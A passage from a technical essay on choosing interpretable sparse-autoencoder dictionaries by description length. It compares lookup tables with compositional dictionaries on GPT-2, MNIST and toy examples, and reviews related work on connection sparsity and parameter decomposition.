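That difference of 1.44 bits is the largest penalty that independent coding can ever give a complete lookup table. If latent *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of datapoints, and exactly one latent is active each time, the separate entropies add up to

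$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i} \;+\; \sum_i (1-p_i)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the data, and no exact code can be shorter than that. The second sum is the waste. Since ln (1/(1 − *p*)) is at most *p*/(1 − *p*), each term in the second sum is at most *p*ᵢ log₂ e. The fractions *p*ᵢ add up to 1, so the total waste is at most log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, however many entries the table has. For the lookup table of GPT-2's training tokens, independent coding raises the code length of the index from 28.2 bits to 29.6.

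### Handwritten digits

The MNIST experiment by Ayonrinde and colleagues seems to contradict this, because their sparsest dictionaries had long codes. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders to a mean squared test error of 0.0150, typically for more than a thousand passes through the data. They then rounded the latent values as coarsely as they could without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Rounding to about 5 bits per nonzero value changed the error by only 0.0001, roughly as much as it varied between runs. They computed each latent's entropy from the distribution of its rounded values and added up the entropies.

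The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. In narrower dictionaries with more active latents, the code length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that the values took up most of it. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the densest settings, the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. In the widest and sparsest dictionaries, whose latents resembled whole digits, specifying which latents were active added more bits than were saved on values.

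An earlier experiment on artificial data gave a similar result. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, proposed choosing the dictionary size by the total information in the latent values and the dictionary. The team generated sparse vectors, projected them into 32 dimensions and tried to recover them with dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionaries of the correct size gave the best tradeoffs between information and error. Ayonrinde and colleagues found their minimum on real images and did not count the bits in the dictionary.

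A lookup table did not win on MNIST. A table of all 60,000 training images would need 21 bits per image, 16 for the index and 5 for the value. By the same formula, a dictionary of 100 strokes with five active at a time would need 58. The table would very likely have had the shortest code if it had met the error tolerance. But the tolerance applied to test images, which the closest stored digit matches only approximately. A dictionary of near-digits presumably has to combine several of them to get close enough, and each one adds a long index to the code.

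In this experiment, test error therefore narrowed the choice to dictionaries that could reconstruct new digits to the same accuracy, and among those, counting the bits for each index favoured strokes over near-digits, which L0 would not have done. The comparison did not include a complete lookup table or count the bits needed to describe the atoms. Ayonrinde and colleagues also used description length only to choose among autoencoders that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They suggest adding entropy to the loss as future work. Training that minimized entropy directly might find short codes that none of their candidates had.

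The evidence that strokes are the better explanation is also fairly thin. It comes from inspecting latents from one small dataset, chosen to range from frequently to rarely active. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that code length began to rise at about the width where dead latents started to accumulate, which would give researchers a second sign that a dictionary is too wide, but they didn't test this systematically.

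### Defining the dictionary out of the cost

Some later work drops even the index cost. It starts from rate-distortion theory, in which the rate is the length of the message and the distortion is the error in the receiver's reconstruction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the latent values as the rate. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0. The sender and receiver agree on the autoencoder in advance, so its parameters are "shared infrastructure" and do not count towards the rate. By this definition, a lookup table has a rate of 1 and no distortion.

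Mencattini and colleagues accept that rate and distortion can't identify an interpretable dictionary, and they add polysemanticity as a third quantity. For each atom, they find the true concept it is most closely aligned with and subtract the squared cosine between the two from 1. Polysemanticity is the average of these values over all atoms, so it is 0 if every atom matches a single concept. In the six-factor example, the 60-atom dictionary scores 0. Each atom in the lookup table has a cosine of 1/√6 with each of its six values, so the table scores 5/6. This measure distinguishes the lookup table from the 60-atom dictionary, but calculating it requires already knowing the true concepts.

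Their first result is that requiring less polysemanticity can never lower the rate needed for a given distortion. This holds for any data because the best member of a restricted set can't be better than the best member of the full set. The same argument doesn't show whether the requirement raises the rate at all.

To measure how much monosemanticity adds to the rate, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are on or off, that their directions are orthogonal, and that every atom is a plain sum of concepts. If each atom stands for a single concept, rate and distortion always add up to the average number of concepts in a datapoint, because each concept present either takes one active latent or, if left out, adds one unit of squared error. For the six-factor pictures the sum is 6, so a dictionary of single concepts needs six active latents to avoid error and has an error of 5 with only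 one. The lookup table has no error with one active latent. Mencattini and colleagues call the extra latents a rate tax on monosemanticity.

They also work out when merging reduces error in a dictionary that is too small. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two atoms. One atom for A and B together plus one for C gives a lower error than separate atoms for B and C if A is present in more than half of the datapoints that contain B. This can happen even when the concepts are independent. If each is present in 60% of datapoints, separate atoms for B and C miss A and have an average error of 0.6. The merged dictionary is wrong only when exactly one of A and B is present, which gives an error of 0.48. It also has a lower L0, 0.96 instead of 1.2. A shortage of atoms can therefore encourage merging, just as an unlimited supply does.

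In an experiment with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with penalties of varying strength on polysemanticity. As the theory predicts, lower polysemanticity came with a higher rate or a higher error. The results for real language models were less clear. The researchers expect an autoencoder with both a lower rate and a lower error than another to be more polysemantic, and they checked whether nine existing measures of autoencoder quality agree with this on autoencoders for Google's Gemma. The automated interpretability score, which relies on a language model's judgement, gave the opposite ranking in 89% of such pairs of TopK autoencoders. They conclude that the score may be unreliable. But their theorem concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder possible within a given budget, and a trained autoencoder may be far from that optimum,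 so the score could also be right about the autoencoders they examined.

Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires different training data, and that a new architecture or optimizer isn't enough. This inference depends on measuring the rate as a count of active latents. In the six-factor example, the penalty disappears with a joint code. For the 20 yes-or-no properties, even independent coding lets the dictionary of single concepts use fewer bits than the lookup table. The inference also depends on not counting the dictionary that sender and receiver share. To decode a 35-bit message about a GPT-2 token, the receiver must already have 300 million atoms of 768 numbers each.

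## What charging for the dictionary blocks

Those 300 million atoms belong in the message too. Suppose there are *N* datapoints of *d* numbers each, and each coordinate of an atom takes *w* bits. The complete two-part message then has a length of about

$$N\,L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\;+\;D\,d\,w$$

The first term is the activation bits from the previous section. The second is the dictionary bits, which the sender transmits once. Spread over the dataset, they add *Ddw*/*N* bits per datapoint. The encoder adds no bits because the receiver only has to decode, and the offset *b* adds only one more vector.

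Ayonrinde and colleagues start from the same two parts but leave out the second, the decoder. They reason that the latent values take more bits as the dataset grows while the decoder stays the same size, so the latent values dominate when there is a lot of data. This is true of a dictionary of fixed size. A lookup table, however, needs a new atom for every new datapoint, so *D* equals *N* and the dictionary takes *dw* bits per datapoint however large the dataset gets. The table of all possible 128-token sequences does have a fixed size, but no dataset could be large enough to make its bits per datapoint negligible.

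### The ledger for GPT-2

At 8 bits for each of its 768 coordinates, one atom takes 6,144 bits. For the 300 million training tokens, the ledger looks like this:

| Description of one token | Activation bits | Dictionary bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.5 | 1,405.5 |
| Raw activations, 8 bits per number | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 |
| Lookup table of the training tokens | 35 | 6,144 | 6,179 |

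The lookup table had by far the shortest code when only activation bits counted. With the dictionary included, its code is more than four times as long as the autoencoder's, and 35 bits longer than sending the activations as they are. It is longer than the raw activations because each atom is a copy of a datapoint, so the message contains all the raw data plus an index and a value for each token. The lighthouse keeper's thousand-entry codebook failed in the same way.

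The autoencoder's dictionary, by contrast, adds very few bits per token. Doubling its width to 50,000 latents would add half a bit per token for atoms and 65 bits for longer indices. If L0 stays at 65, storing one more atom takes fewer bits than the resulting increase in index length until the dictionary has about 4.6 million atoms. Counting dictionary bits therefore rules out memorizing a whole dataset of this kind, but it hardly affects the choice between the widths that researchers normally use.

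### How often must an atom be used?

Storing an atom takes *dw* bits once, and the atom saves *s* bits each time it replaces a longer description. It shortens the message if it is active more than *dw*/*s* times.

Suppose an atom that stores one whole GPT-2 datapoint is added to the autoencoder's 25,000 atoms. It shortens that datapoint's description from 1,405 bits to about 40, saving about 1,365 bits each time the datapoint occurs. Storing the atom takes 6,144 bits, so adding it reduces the total description length if the datapoint occurs at least five times (6,144/1,365 = 4.5). An atom that merges only two latents saves about 22 bits per use, so it needs nearly 300 uses.

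This calculation assumes that the sender gives rare latents long codewords so that common latents can keep short ones. If all indices have the same length, adding one atom slightly lengthens each of the 19.5 billion indices in the message. This adds 1.1 million bits in total, and the datapoint would have to occur about 820 times.

Some datapoints, such as the activations at common first tokens, recur often enough that dedicated atoms for them would shorten the message. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first token of a sequence depend only on that token. The 300 million tokens make 2.3 million sequences of 128, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a first-token vector occurs 47 times on average. At later positions, a vector repeats exactly only if all the text up to that point is the same, so repeats soon become rare.

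Memorization is therefore sometimes the right answer by this standard, since a datapoint that keeps coming back is itself a regularity. But the rule has a less welcome consequence when the number of possible datapoints is limited. The six-factor pictures have vectors with 60 coordinates, so an atom costs 480 bits at 8 bits per coordinate. If we use the formula *L*₀ log₂ *D* for the activation bits, the best of the four dictionaries depends on the size of the dataset:

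| Pictures in the dataset | Dictionary with the shortest message | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 11,000 | single values | 60 |
| 11,000 to 300,000 | combinations of two | 300 |
| 300,000 to 240 million | combinations of three | 2,000 |
| more than 240 million | whole pictures | 1,000,000 |

This is the same sequence of steps that lowered L0. Charging for the dictionary delays each step, but doesn't prevent it when there is enough repetition. In a dataset of 8 billion pictures, the million atoms add only 0.06 bits per picture.

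The problem arises because the activation code wastes bits on the 60-atom dictionary. With a joint code, all four dictionaries need 19.9 activation bits, so the smallest one always gives the shortest message. Such a code is easy to write here. The receiver only has to know which ten latents are colours, which ten are shapes and so on, and the sender transmits one choice out of ten for each factor. In this example, the compositional dictionary gives the shortest message at every dataset size only if the researcher uses a joint code and also counts the bits needed to describe the atoms.

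### Atoms at the autoencoder's accuracy

The GPT-2 ledger also compares an autoencoder with 7% error to atoms that are almost exact. A fair comparison would use the same error for both.

One way to shorten the lookup table's code is to store its atoms less precisely. If the coordinates have a Gaussian distribution, rounding each to the best eight levels leaves an error of about 3.5% of the variance, and rounding to four levels leaves about 12%. A 7% tolerance therefore requires three bits per coordinate. An atom then takes 2,304 bits, and the lookup table takes about 2,340 bits per token. That is 1.7 times the length of the autoencoder's code, down from 4.4 times. An atom for a whole datapoint now breaks even the second time the datapoint occurs.

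The other way is to require both the autoencoder and the lookup table to reproduce the data exactly. The sender must then add the autoencoder's error to the message. Since the error has 7% of the original variance, each of its numbers takes about 1.9 fewer bits than an original one at the same precision. The error takes about 4,670 bits, which brings the autoencoder's total to about 6,080, while the lookup table needs 6,179. On these assumptions, most of the autoencoder's apparent advantage came from omitting the error.

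Atoms can also be stored more efficiently than by rounding each coordinate separately. At a 7% error, an ideal code for Gaussian numbers needs about 1,470 bits per vector (calculated in the previous section), which puts the lookup table at about 1,505 bits. This assumes that the 768 numbers are unrelated and equally variable. If half of the directions in activation space instead carry 90% of the variance, the ideal code needs only 1,190 bits, and the lookup table becomes shorter than the autoencoder's code.

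The autoencoder's code could also be shortened, for instance by dropping the 302 bits that record the order of the active latents, so the arithmetic doesn't show which description is shorter. A lookup table with well-compressed atoms is a compressed copy of the data with an index, so an autoencoder gives a shorter description only if sums of latents compress activations better than the best direct method does.

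### Which descriptions are allowed?

One way to compress the lookup table's atoms is to write each as a sum of 65 entries from the autoencoder's dictionary. Each atom then takes 1,405 bits, plus half a bit for the smaller dictionary. The table's total is about 1,440 bits per token, only 35 more than the autoencoder's, so the penalty for memorizing 300 million datapoints shrinks to 2.5%.

This table is an autoencoder with a pointless extra layer, and a person could ignore the layer and study the 25,000 atoms underneath. But the example shows why the rules for writing down atoms matter. A lookup table takes many bits to describe if the sender must spell out every atom coordinate by coordinate, but not if atoms may refer to other atoms.

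In their exchange, Erik and Sharkey had not settled which parts a description may use, and Erik saw conceptual difficulties in specifying them. He expected that if any computer program counts as a description, the shortest program would easily beat a sparse autoencoder.

GPT-2 itself is such a program. Its 124 million parameters take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, or 13 bits per token of the training set. The text takes at most another 15.6 bits per token. A receiver who has both can run the network and obtain every activation exactly, using 29 bits per token instead of 1,405. But this description doesn't help explain the network, because it includes the whole network unexplained.

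Comparing description lengths requires first restricting the language of descriptions, and the result depends partly on that restriction. One restriction Erik considered was to describe the network as a graph of linear maps and count the parameters. He also suggested counting a circuit's edges, which he thought was more promising, but he doubted that autoencoders would score better on that measure than the original network. Sharkey also wanted a more formal definition, perhaps in terms of Turing machines, but said he wasn't well placed to provide one.

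One reasonable defence of counting every atom at its full, uncompressed length is that a person has to work out what each latent means, and that work doesn't get easier when the atom's coordinates compress well. A dictionary with 300 million latents needs 300 million labels, while the autoencoder needs 25,000. On this view, the bits counted for an atom represent the effort of understanding it. But that makes 8 bits per coordinate an arbitrary figure, and a fixed number of bits per latent would express the idea more directly. The defence also gives up the claim that the shortest description, without further assumptions, is the best explanation.

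### Choosing a dictionary by its total length

Researchers were counting atoms toward description length well before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) described 8-by-8-pixel patches of photographs as sums of learned atoms. Their encoded message contains the atoms, the coefficients for each patch and the remaining error. Including the error means that every dictionary describes the image to the same precision, because any detail the atoms miss is encoded in the error and adds to the message's length.

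With *n* patches, they round each coordinate to steps of 1/√*n*, which takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits. Finer steps would describe noise, because *n* noisy examples determine a coordinate only to roughly that accuracy. They save more bits by predicting each pixel of an atom from its neighbours and encoding only the difference, which works because image atoms tend to be smooth.

The total message length determines when the learning procedure stops. The forward version starts with an empty dictionary and adds an atom that captures as much of the remaining error as possible. It then adjusts the whole dictionary and repeats until the message stops getting shorter. The backward version starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used atoms for as long as that shortens the message. Starting from 256 standard wave patterns, the backward version kept 250 atoms for a large collection of photographs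 and compressed new images from 8 to 4.1 bits per pixel.

The two versions disagreed about how many atoms a single test image needs:

| Procedure | Atoms | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| forward, with less adjustment after each new atom | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, yet the message lengths differ by less than 2%. All three procedures avoided memorizing the image. But message lengths this close are weak evidence of how many atoms there really are, and a small change in the coding rules could greatly change the estimate.

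A sharper minimum appeared in the previous section's experiment on artificial data. Anthropic's team suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations, the one with the least "total information". To estimate this, they sorted the latent values and the atoms' coordinates into separate 100-bin histograms and added up the bits needed to encode each entry, based on how common its bin was. An atom in their 32-dimensional space therefore needs at most about 213 bits on average, which happens when all the bins are equally common.

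When the team plotted total information against reconstruction error, the curves improved until the dictionary reached the true number of factors, then "bounced" and got worse. Dictionaries of that size also matched the true atoms most closely. The team wrote that a similar bounce in real activations would be significant evidence of real features to find. But the artificial data was built from known factors, and Bricken and colleagues later found total information a poor guide to interpretability in a real language model.

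Fel and colleagues count the dictionary in the description length when they compare blocks of directions with ordinary autoencoders on DINOv3. The description has four parts: which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose length is spread over all tokens. They choose the error tolerance by degrading DINOv3's activations and checking when simple readouts stop working. Image classification and segmentation get only slightly worse as long as 80% of the variance is kept, but depth estimation needs 90%.

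The comparison covers 288 trained dictionaries, with block sizes of 1 to 32 directions, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and 8 to 64 blocks active at a time. A block size of 1 corresponds to an ordinary autoencoder. At a 20% error, the design with perpendicular directions inside each block gave the shortest description at block sizes of 2 to 4, for every dictionary width. Without that constraint, the preference was weaker and the best size was between 1 and 3, so an ordinary autoencoder was sometimes as good as any. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima are shallow and come from a coarse grid, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

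Dictionary bits make little practical difference here. They matter in principle because a dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many directions as one with the same number of single-direction blocks, while its indices are the same length. For 32,768 blocks and an assumed 300 million tokens, going from one direction per block to four raises the dictionary's share from about 1.2 to 4.7 bits per token. Naming 32 active blocks takes about 360 bits per token, so the result depends mainly on the other three parts.

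A complete lookup table would score very badly by this measure. Fel and colleagues, like Ramírez and Sapiro, assign ½ log₂ *N* bits to each free parameter in the dictionary, which is 14 bits for 300 million tokens. A dictionary with one atom per token would take about 10,800 bits per token. But this rule suits coordinates that many datapoints help to determine, and an atom active on a single datapoint is determined by that datapoint alone. An ideal Gaussian code stores a coordinate in about 1.2 bits at a 20% error, so the lookup table's bad score is partly a result of the rule.

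### A penalty on each atom in training

Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a charge for atoms to the training loss without counting bits. In the notation used here, with *z*ₙᵢ for the value of latent *i* on datapoint *n*, they minimize

$$\sum_n \lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{n,i} z_{ni}+\lambda_2\sum_i \max_n z_{ni}$$

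The first two terms are the familiar error and L1 penalty. The third penalizes each latent's highest value in the dataset. A latent that never activates adds nothing to this term, and one whose highest value is 1 adds λ₂, whether it reaches that value once or a thousand times.

This produces a reuse rule much like the one for bits. If a latent is active on *m* datapoints with equal strength, the penalty per unit of activity is λ₁ + λ₂/*m*. The second term is λ₂ for a latent used once and only λ₂/1000 for one used a thousand times. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing a latent lowers the loss if this penalty is more than twice the latent's best match with the error that the other atoms leave on any datapoint. A rarely used latent therefore has to correct large errors to stay in the dictionary.

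As with bits, the dictionary penalty matters less as the dataset grows. In the example with ten colours and ten shapes, the atoms' highest values add up to 20 for the compositional dictionary and 141 for the lookup table. But the table's L1 penalty is lower by 0.59λ₁ on every picture. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the table has the lower loss again once the dataset exceeds about 207 pictures, or about two for each of the table's atoms. Preventing this requires raising λ₂ in proportion to the size of the dataset.

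Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 8-by-8 patches of small grey images, with 128 atoms available. On 2,000 training patches from CIFAR-100, their method used 19 atoms and had a root-mean-square error of 0.099. A JumpReLU autoencoder used 61 atoms and had an error of 0.104, but it trained in 3 seconds, compared with 44 for their method. K-SVD, an older dictionary-learning method, used 20 atoms but had an error of 0.152. The errors of the new method and the autoencoder varied between runs by more than the gap between the two methods, so the clearer gain is in the number of atoms. That number depends on the threshold for counting an atom as active, which comes from Zhao and colleagues' own model.

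Removing the penalty on highest values raised the error from 0.099 to 0.112. A penalty normally makes a solution simpler but less accurate, so this suggests that forcing the method to reuse atoms also helped it find better ones. The experiments measure compression and image quality, so they don't show whether the 19 atoms are easier to interpret than the autoencoder's 61.

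## What charging for connections adds

Two networks can have the same activations at one layer but compute different things from them. The activation bits and dictionary bits for that layer would be the same for both. To describe what a network computes, the sender also has to state how the latents in one layer determine those in the next.

For each connection, the sender gives the numbers of the two latents and the weight. Between dictionaries of *D*₁ and *D*₂ latents, a connection with a *w*-bit weight takes

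$$\log_2 D_1+\log_2 D_2+w$$

bits. For two dictionaries of 25,000 latents and an 8-bit weight, that is about 37 bits.

### Active connections and distinct connections

One way to count connections is to include only those that are active on a given input, meaning that both of their latents fire. Another is to count each distinct connection in the whole graph once, no matter how many inputs use it.

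We can extend the example with ten colours and ten shapes to a three-layer network that passes colour and shape on unchanged. With a compositional dictionary at every layer, "red" connects to "red" in the next layer, "circle" to "circle", and so on. With a lookup table at every layer, each of the 100 pair latents connects to its own copy in the next layer.

| Dictionaries in the three layers | Atoms | Distinct connections | Active per picture |
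|---|---|---|---|
| compositional throughout | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| lookup table throughout | 300 | 200 | 2 |
| lookup table in the middle layer only | 140 | 400 | 4 |

If the sender has to transmit the active connections for every picture, the lookup tables have the shorter description, at 43 bits per picture compared with 67 for the compositional graph. Each of their connections takes 21.3 bits instead of 16.6 because the indices are longer, but a picture uses only two connections. Counting active connections therefore rewards memorization, just as L0 does.

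Counting each distinct connection once reverses the order. The compositional graph takes 666 bits and the lookup tables take 4,258.

As with dictionary bits, a wasteful activation code can cancel this advantage once enough pictures are sent. A receiver who knows the connections can work out the later layers from the first, so the sender only has to transmit the first layer's latents. By the formula *L*₀ log₂ *D*, these take 8.6 bits per picture with the compositional dictionary and 6.6 with the table. The table's saving of two bits per picture offsets its extra connections after about 1,800 pictures. With a joint code, both need 6.6 bits per picture, so the graph with 40 connections gives the shorter message at every dataset size.

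When every layer has the same kind of dictionary, counting connections adds little to counting atoms, since the lookup tables have five times as many of both. The connection count is more informative in the last row of the table, where only the middle layer has pair latents. These latents require 400 connections, because each one has to read a colour and a shape from the layer before and pass both on to the layer after. Merging colour and shape therefore requires many connections in a network that otherwise keeps them separate.

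### When the network itself has memorized

Now suppose the network gives each of the 100 coloured shapes one of ten labels, chosen at random. Knowing that a picture is red doesn't help predict its label.

In general, no sum of separate contributions from colour and shape can produce such labels. Suppose red circles and blue squares have label A, while red squares and blue circles have label B. Let each picture's score, its evidence for A minus its evidence for B, be a colour term plus a shape term. The two A pictures then have the same total score as the two B pictures, because each total includes the terms for red, blue, circle and square once. But the A total would have to be positive and the B total negative, which is impossible.

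The network needs parts that respond to particular pairs. A natural description has 100 pair latents in the middle layer, with 200 connections from the colours and shapes and 100 to the labels. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the labels, so any description of the rule takes at least 332 bits on average. Here the lookup table correctly describes what the network does.

The first-layer activations can be identical in this network and the one that passes colour and shape on, so measurements of that layer alone could not show which network has memorized the pairs. The connections do show it. In the network that passes colour and shape on, pair latents raise the number of connections from 40 to 400 without changing its output, whereas the labelling network needs them. Connection bits can therefore distinguish a network that memorizes from a dictionary that memorizes.

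For this to work, the count has to start at the network's input. If the labelling network's first layer already contained the pair latents, the graph after that layer would have only 200 connections, compared with 300 for a compositional first layer. But the pair latents would need another 200 connections to get colour and shape from the input, for a total of 400. The compositional first layer needs only 20, for a total of 320.

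### Is the graph smaller than the network?

Erik had doubted that an autoencoder's graph would have fewer edges than the original network, though he thought sparse weights between latents might give it some advantage. Those weights would have to be very sparse. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and has about 4.7 million weights. Dictionaries of 25,000 latents before and after it allow 625 million connections. For the graph to have fewer connections than the MLP has weights, each output latent could depend on at most 189 input latents on average. The limit is lower when measured in bits, because sparse connections need indices to identify the latents they join and a full matrix does not. At 8 bits per weight, the MLP takes 38 million bits, enough for only about 40 connections per output latent.

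In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train for sparse connections directly. They put one TopK autoencoder at the input of an MLP and another at its output. A single function then maps the input latents to the output latents by decoding the input latents, running the MLP and encoding the result. The Jacobian of this function is a grid of slopes, each showing how much one output latent changes for a small change in one input latent. The training loss includes the absolute values of these slopes as an L1 penalty.

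With 32,000 latents on each side, the grid has about a billion entries per token. But only *k* latents fire on each side, so with *k* = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. With a hand-derived formula for these entries, training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

In Pythia language models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At moderate strength, it made reconstruction only slightly worse and left automated interpretability scores about the same. A larger change in an input latent could still have a large effect even where the slope was small, so Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly as much as the slope predicted.

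They also repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights. The trained models had much sparser slopes and improved more with the penalty. Earlier work they cited found roughly equal interpretability scores for autoencoders on trained and random transformers. Sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the network learned that those scores do not detect.

However, the penalty applies to one token at a time, so it covers only the connections active on that token. In the colour-and-shape example, the compositional dictionaries have two slopes of 1 on every picture and the lookup tables have one, so the tables would halve the penalty. The measured sparsity is also an average over tokens, so it doesn't answer Erik's question of how many distinct connections the dictionaries need across a whole dataset.

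### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply the limit to the network itself. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Each remaining weight is one connection, so this limits the number of distinct connections in the whole network. There is also no separate dictionary that could memorize something the network hasn't.

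Specifying which of a network's *N* weights are nonzero takes roughly *L*₀ log *N* bits, where *L*₀ now counts nonzero weights. The expression for specifying which latents are active has the same form, but Gao and colleagues treat the bits for weights as extra freedom for the model rather than as a penalty. In their experiments, larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret.

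They measured interpretability by circuit size. For each of 20 simple tasks on Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs the task when every other node is frozen at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so someone tracing them without knowing the task would still have few connections to check.

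A small circuit is only useful if the network uses it. Deleting only the circuits' few nodes severely damaged performance. One circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding tokens. This led to the prediction that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the model less capable, and training is very inefficient. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a problem. The results also don't resolve Erik's doubt, because they come from networks trained to be sparse. They show that some networks have small circuits, but not that an autoencoder can find equally small ones in an existing dense model.

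### A datapoint the network did not memorize

In the previous section, an atom for a whole datapoint shortened the message if the datapoint recurred often enough. That is reasonable for a description of the data, but it can be wrong for a description of the network.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah asks readers to treat with low confidence, gives an example. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network, and it easily learned the same solution.

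He then repeated one datapoint in the transcoder's training data, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When this point made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that fires on it and writes all three outputs at once. The latents for the three separate numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on that point. The original network doesn't treat the point specially, so the transcoder had memorized something that the network hadn't.

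Latents that memorize a repeated point require both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and in Olah's experiments the product of the two determined whether they formed. They form because one active latent replaces three. The new latent adds three connections from the inputs and three to the outputs, but a sender describes those connections only once and sends fewer activations every time the point recurs. Penalizing distinct connections would therefore delay this kind of memorization but not prevent it.

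Olah tried to fix this by comparing slopes. In the true network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, the datapoint latent makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. For example, suppose a latent computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes its value to all three outputs. It is exactly right on the repeated point. But its 3-by-3 grid of slopes contains nine ones, while the true grid has ones only on the diagonal.

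Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss, using random vectors to estimate it with little compute. This removed the datapoint latent, although the latents for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can still partly get around the test by using latents that have large weights but barely fire. A perfect match may also be undesirable in real networks, because superposition adds small slopes that belong to unrelated features.

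Olah's penalty makes the slopes agree with the network's, whereas the one Farnik's team uses makes them sparse. Agreement matters because the simplest graph may not match how the network computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The output is the same, but the explanation doesn't show how the network reaches it.

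### Dividing up the weights

Another way to tie the description to the network is to build it from the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full list of weights θ as a sum of *C* components:

$$\theta=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c$$

Each component has as many entries as the network has weights, though most of them can be zero. The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components such that a few are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The idealized description length for an input *x* is

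$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

where *P*₍c,l₎ is the part of component *c* in weight matrix *l*. The first term is the index of the component. The second charges α bits for each unit of rank, which is the number of independent directions a matrix reads from and writes to. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a single connection.

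The index term rewards grouping parts that work together. Two rank-one parts that always act together take 2 log₂ *C* + 2α bits as separate components and log₂ *C* + 2α bits as one component. If they act together only some of the time, the merged component wastes bits whenever one of them is idle. With 10,000 components and α = 8, merging two equally common parts saves bits only if each is active on at least about 55% of the inputs where the other is. A very large α leaves every component at rank one, while α = 0 merges everything back into the original network.

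Like the activation bits of an autoencoder, this cost applies to each input separately, and it barely penalizes a larger *C*. Braun and colleagues suggest that, in theory, *C* can't be much larger than the number of weights. For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, such a cap would limit the index to about 27 bits, but it would still allow one component for every two or three of the 300 million training tokens.

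Braun and colleagues give a counterexample showing that requiring the components to add up to the network's weights doesn't prevent memorization either. Most of their components are small expert networks, each able to do one of the original network's tasks but unrelated to how the original does it. One last component equals the original weights minus the sum of all the experts. The components therefore add up to the original weights, and a single expert is enough for any input.

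To exclude this, they require that switching off any combination of the unused components, partly or completely, leaves the output unchanged. The experts fail this requirement because leaving some of them on, without the remainder that cancels them, produces a different network.

The coloured shapes example shows how this rules out a lookup table. A layer that passes 20 values on unchanged is the sum of 20 rank-one components, one for each colour or shape. On a red circle, switching "blue" on or off makes no difference, because the picture contains no blue. A lookup table replaces the 20 components with 100 pair components and a remainder. The "red circle" component alone reproduces a red circle perfectly. But if the "red square" component is also on, it responds to the red and adds half a unit of red and half a unit of square to the output. The lookup table therefore fails the test, even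 though it needs only one component per picture.

Checking every combination is impossible, so Braun and colleagues estimate each component's effect from gradients and keep the components with the largest effects. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one where some mechanisms spanned more than one layer.

### Parameter decomposition in a language model

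*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divides 24 weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents. Of the 38,912 available, about 10,000 were used, and an average token needed 205. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter for each token. During training, an adversary searches for the ways of switching the others partly on or off that most damage the output.

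Bushnaq and colleagues show why the ablation test is needed by describing a decomposition with one made-up component per datapoint, which they call "a giant lookup table". Without the test, this decomposition would match every output in the training data while having no relation to the network's mechanisms.

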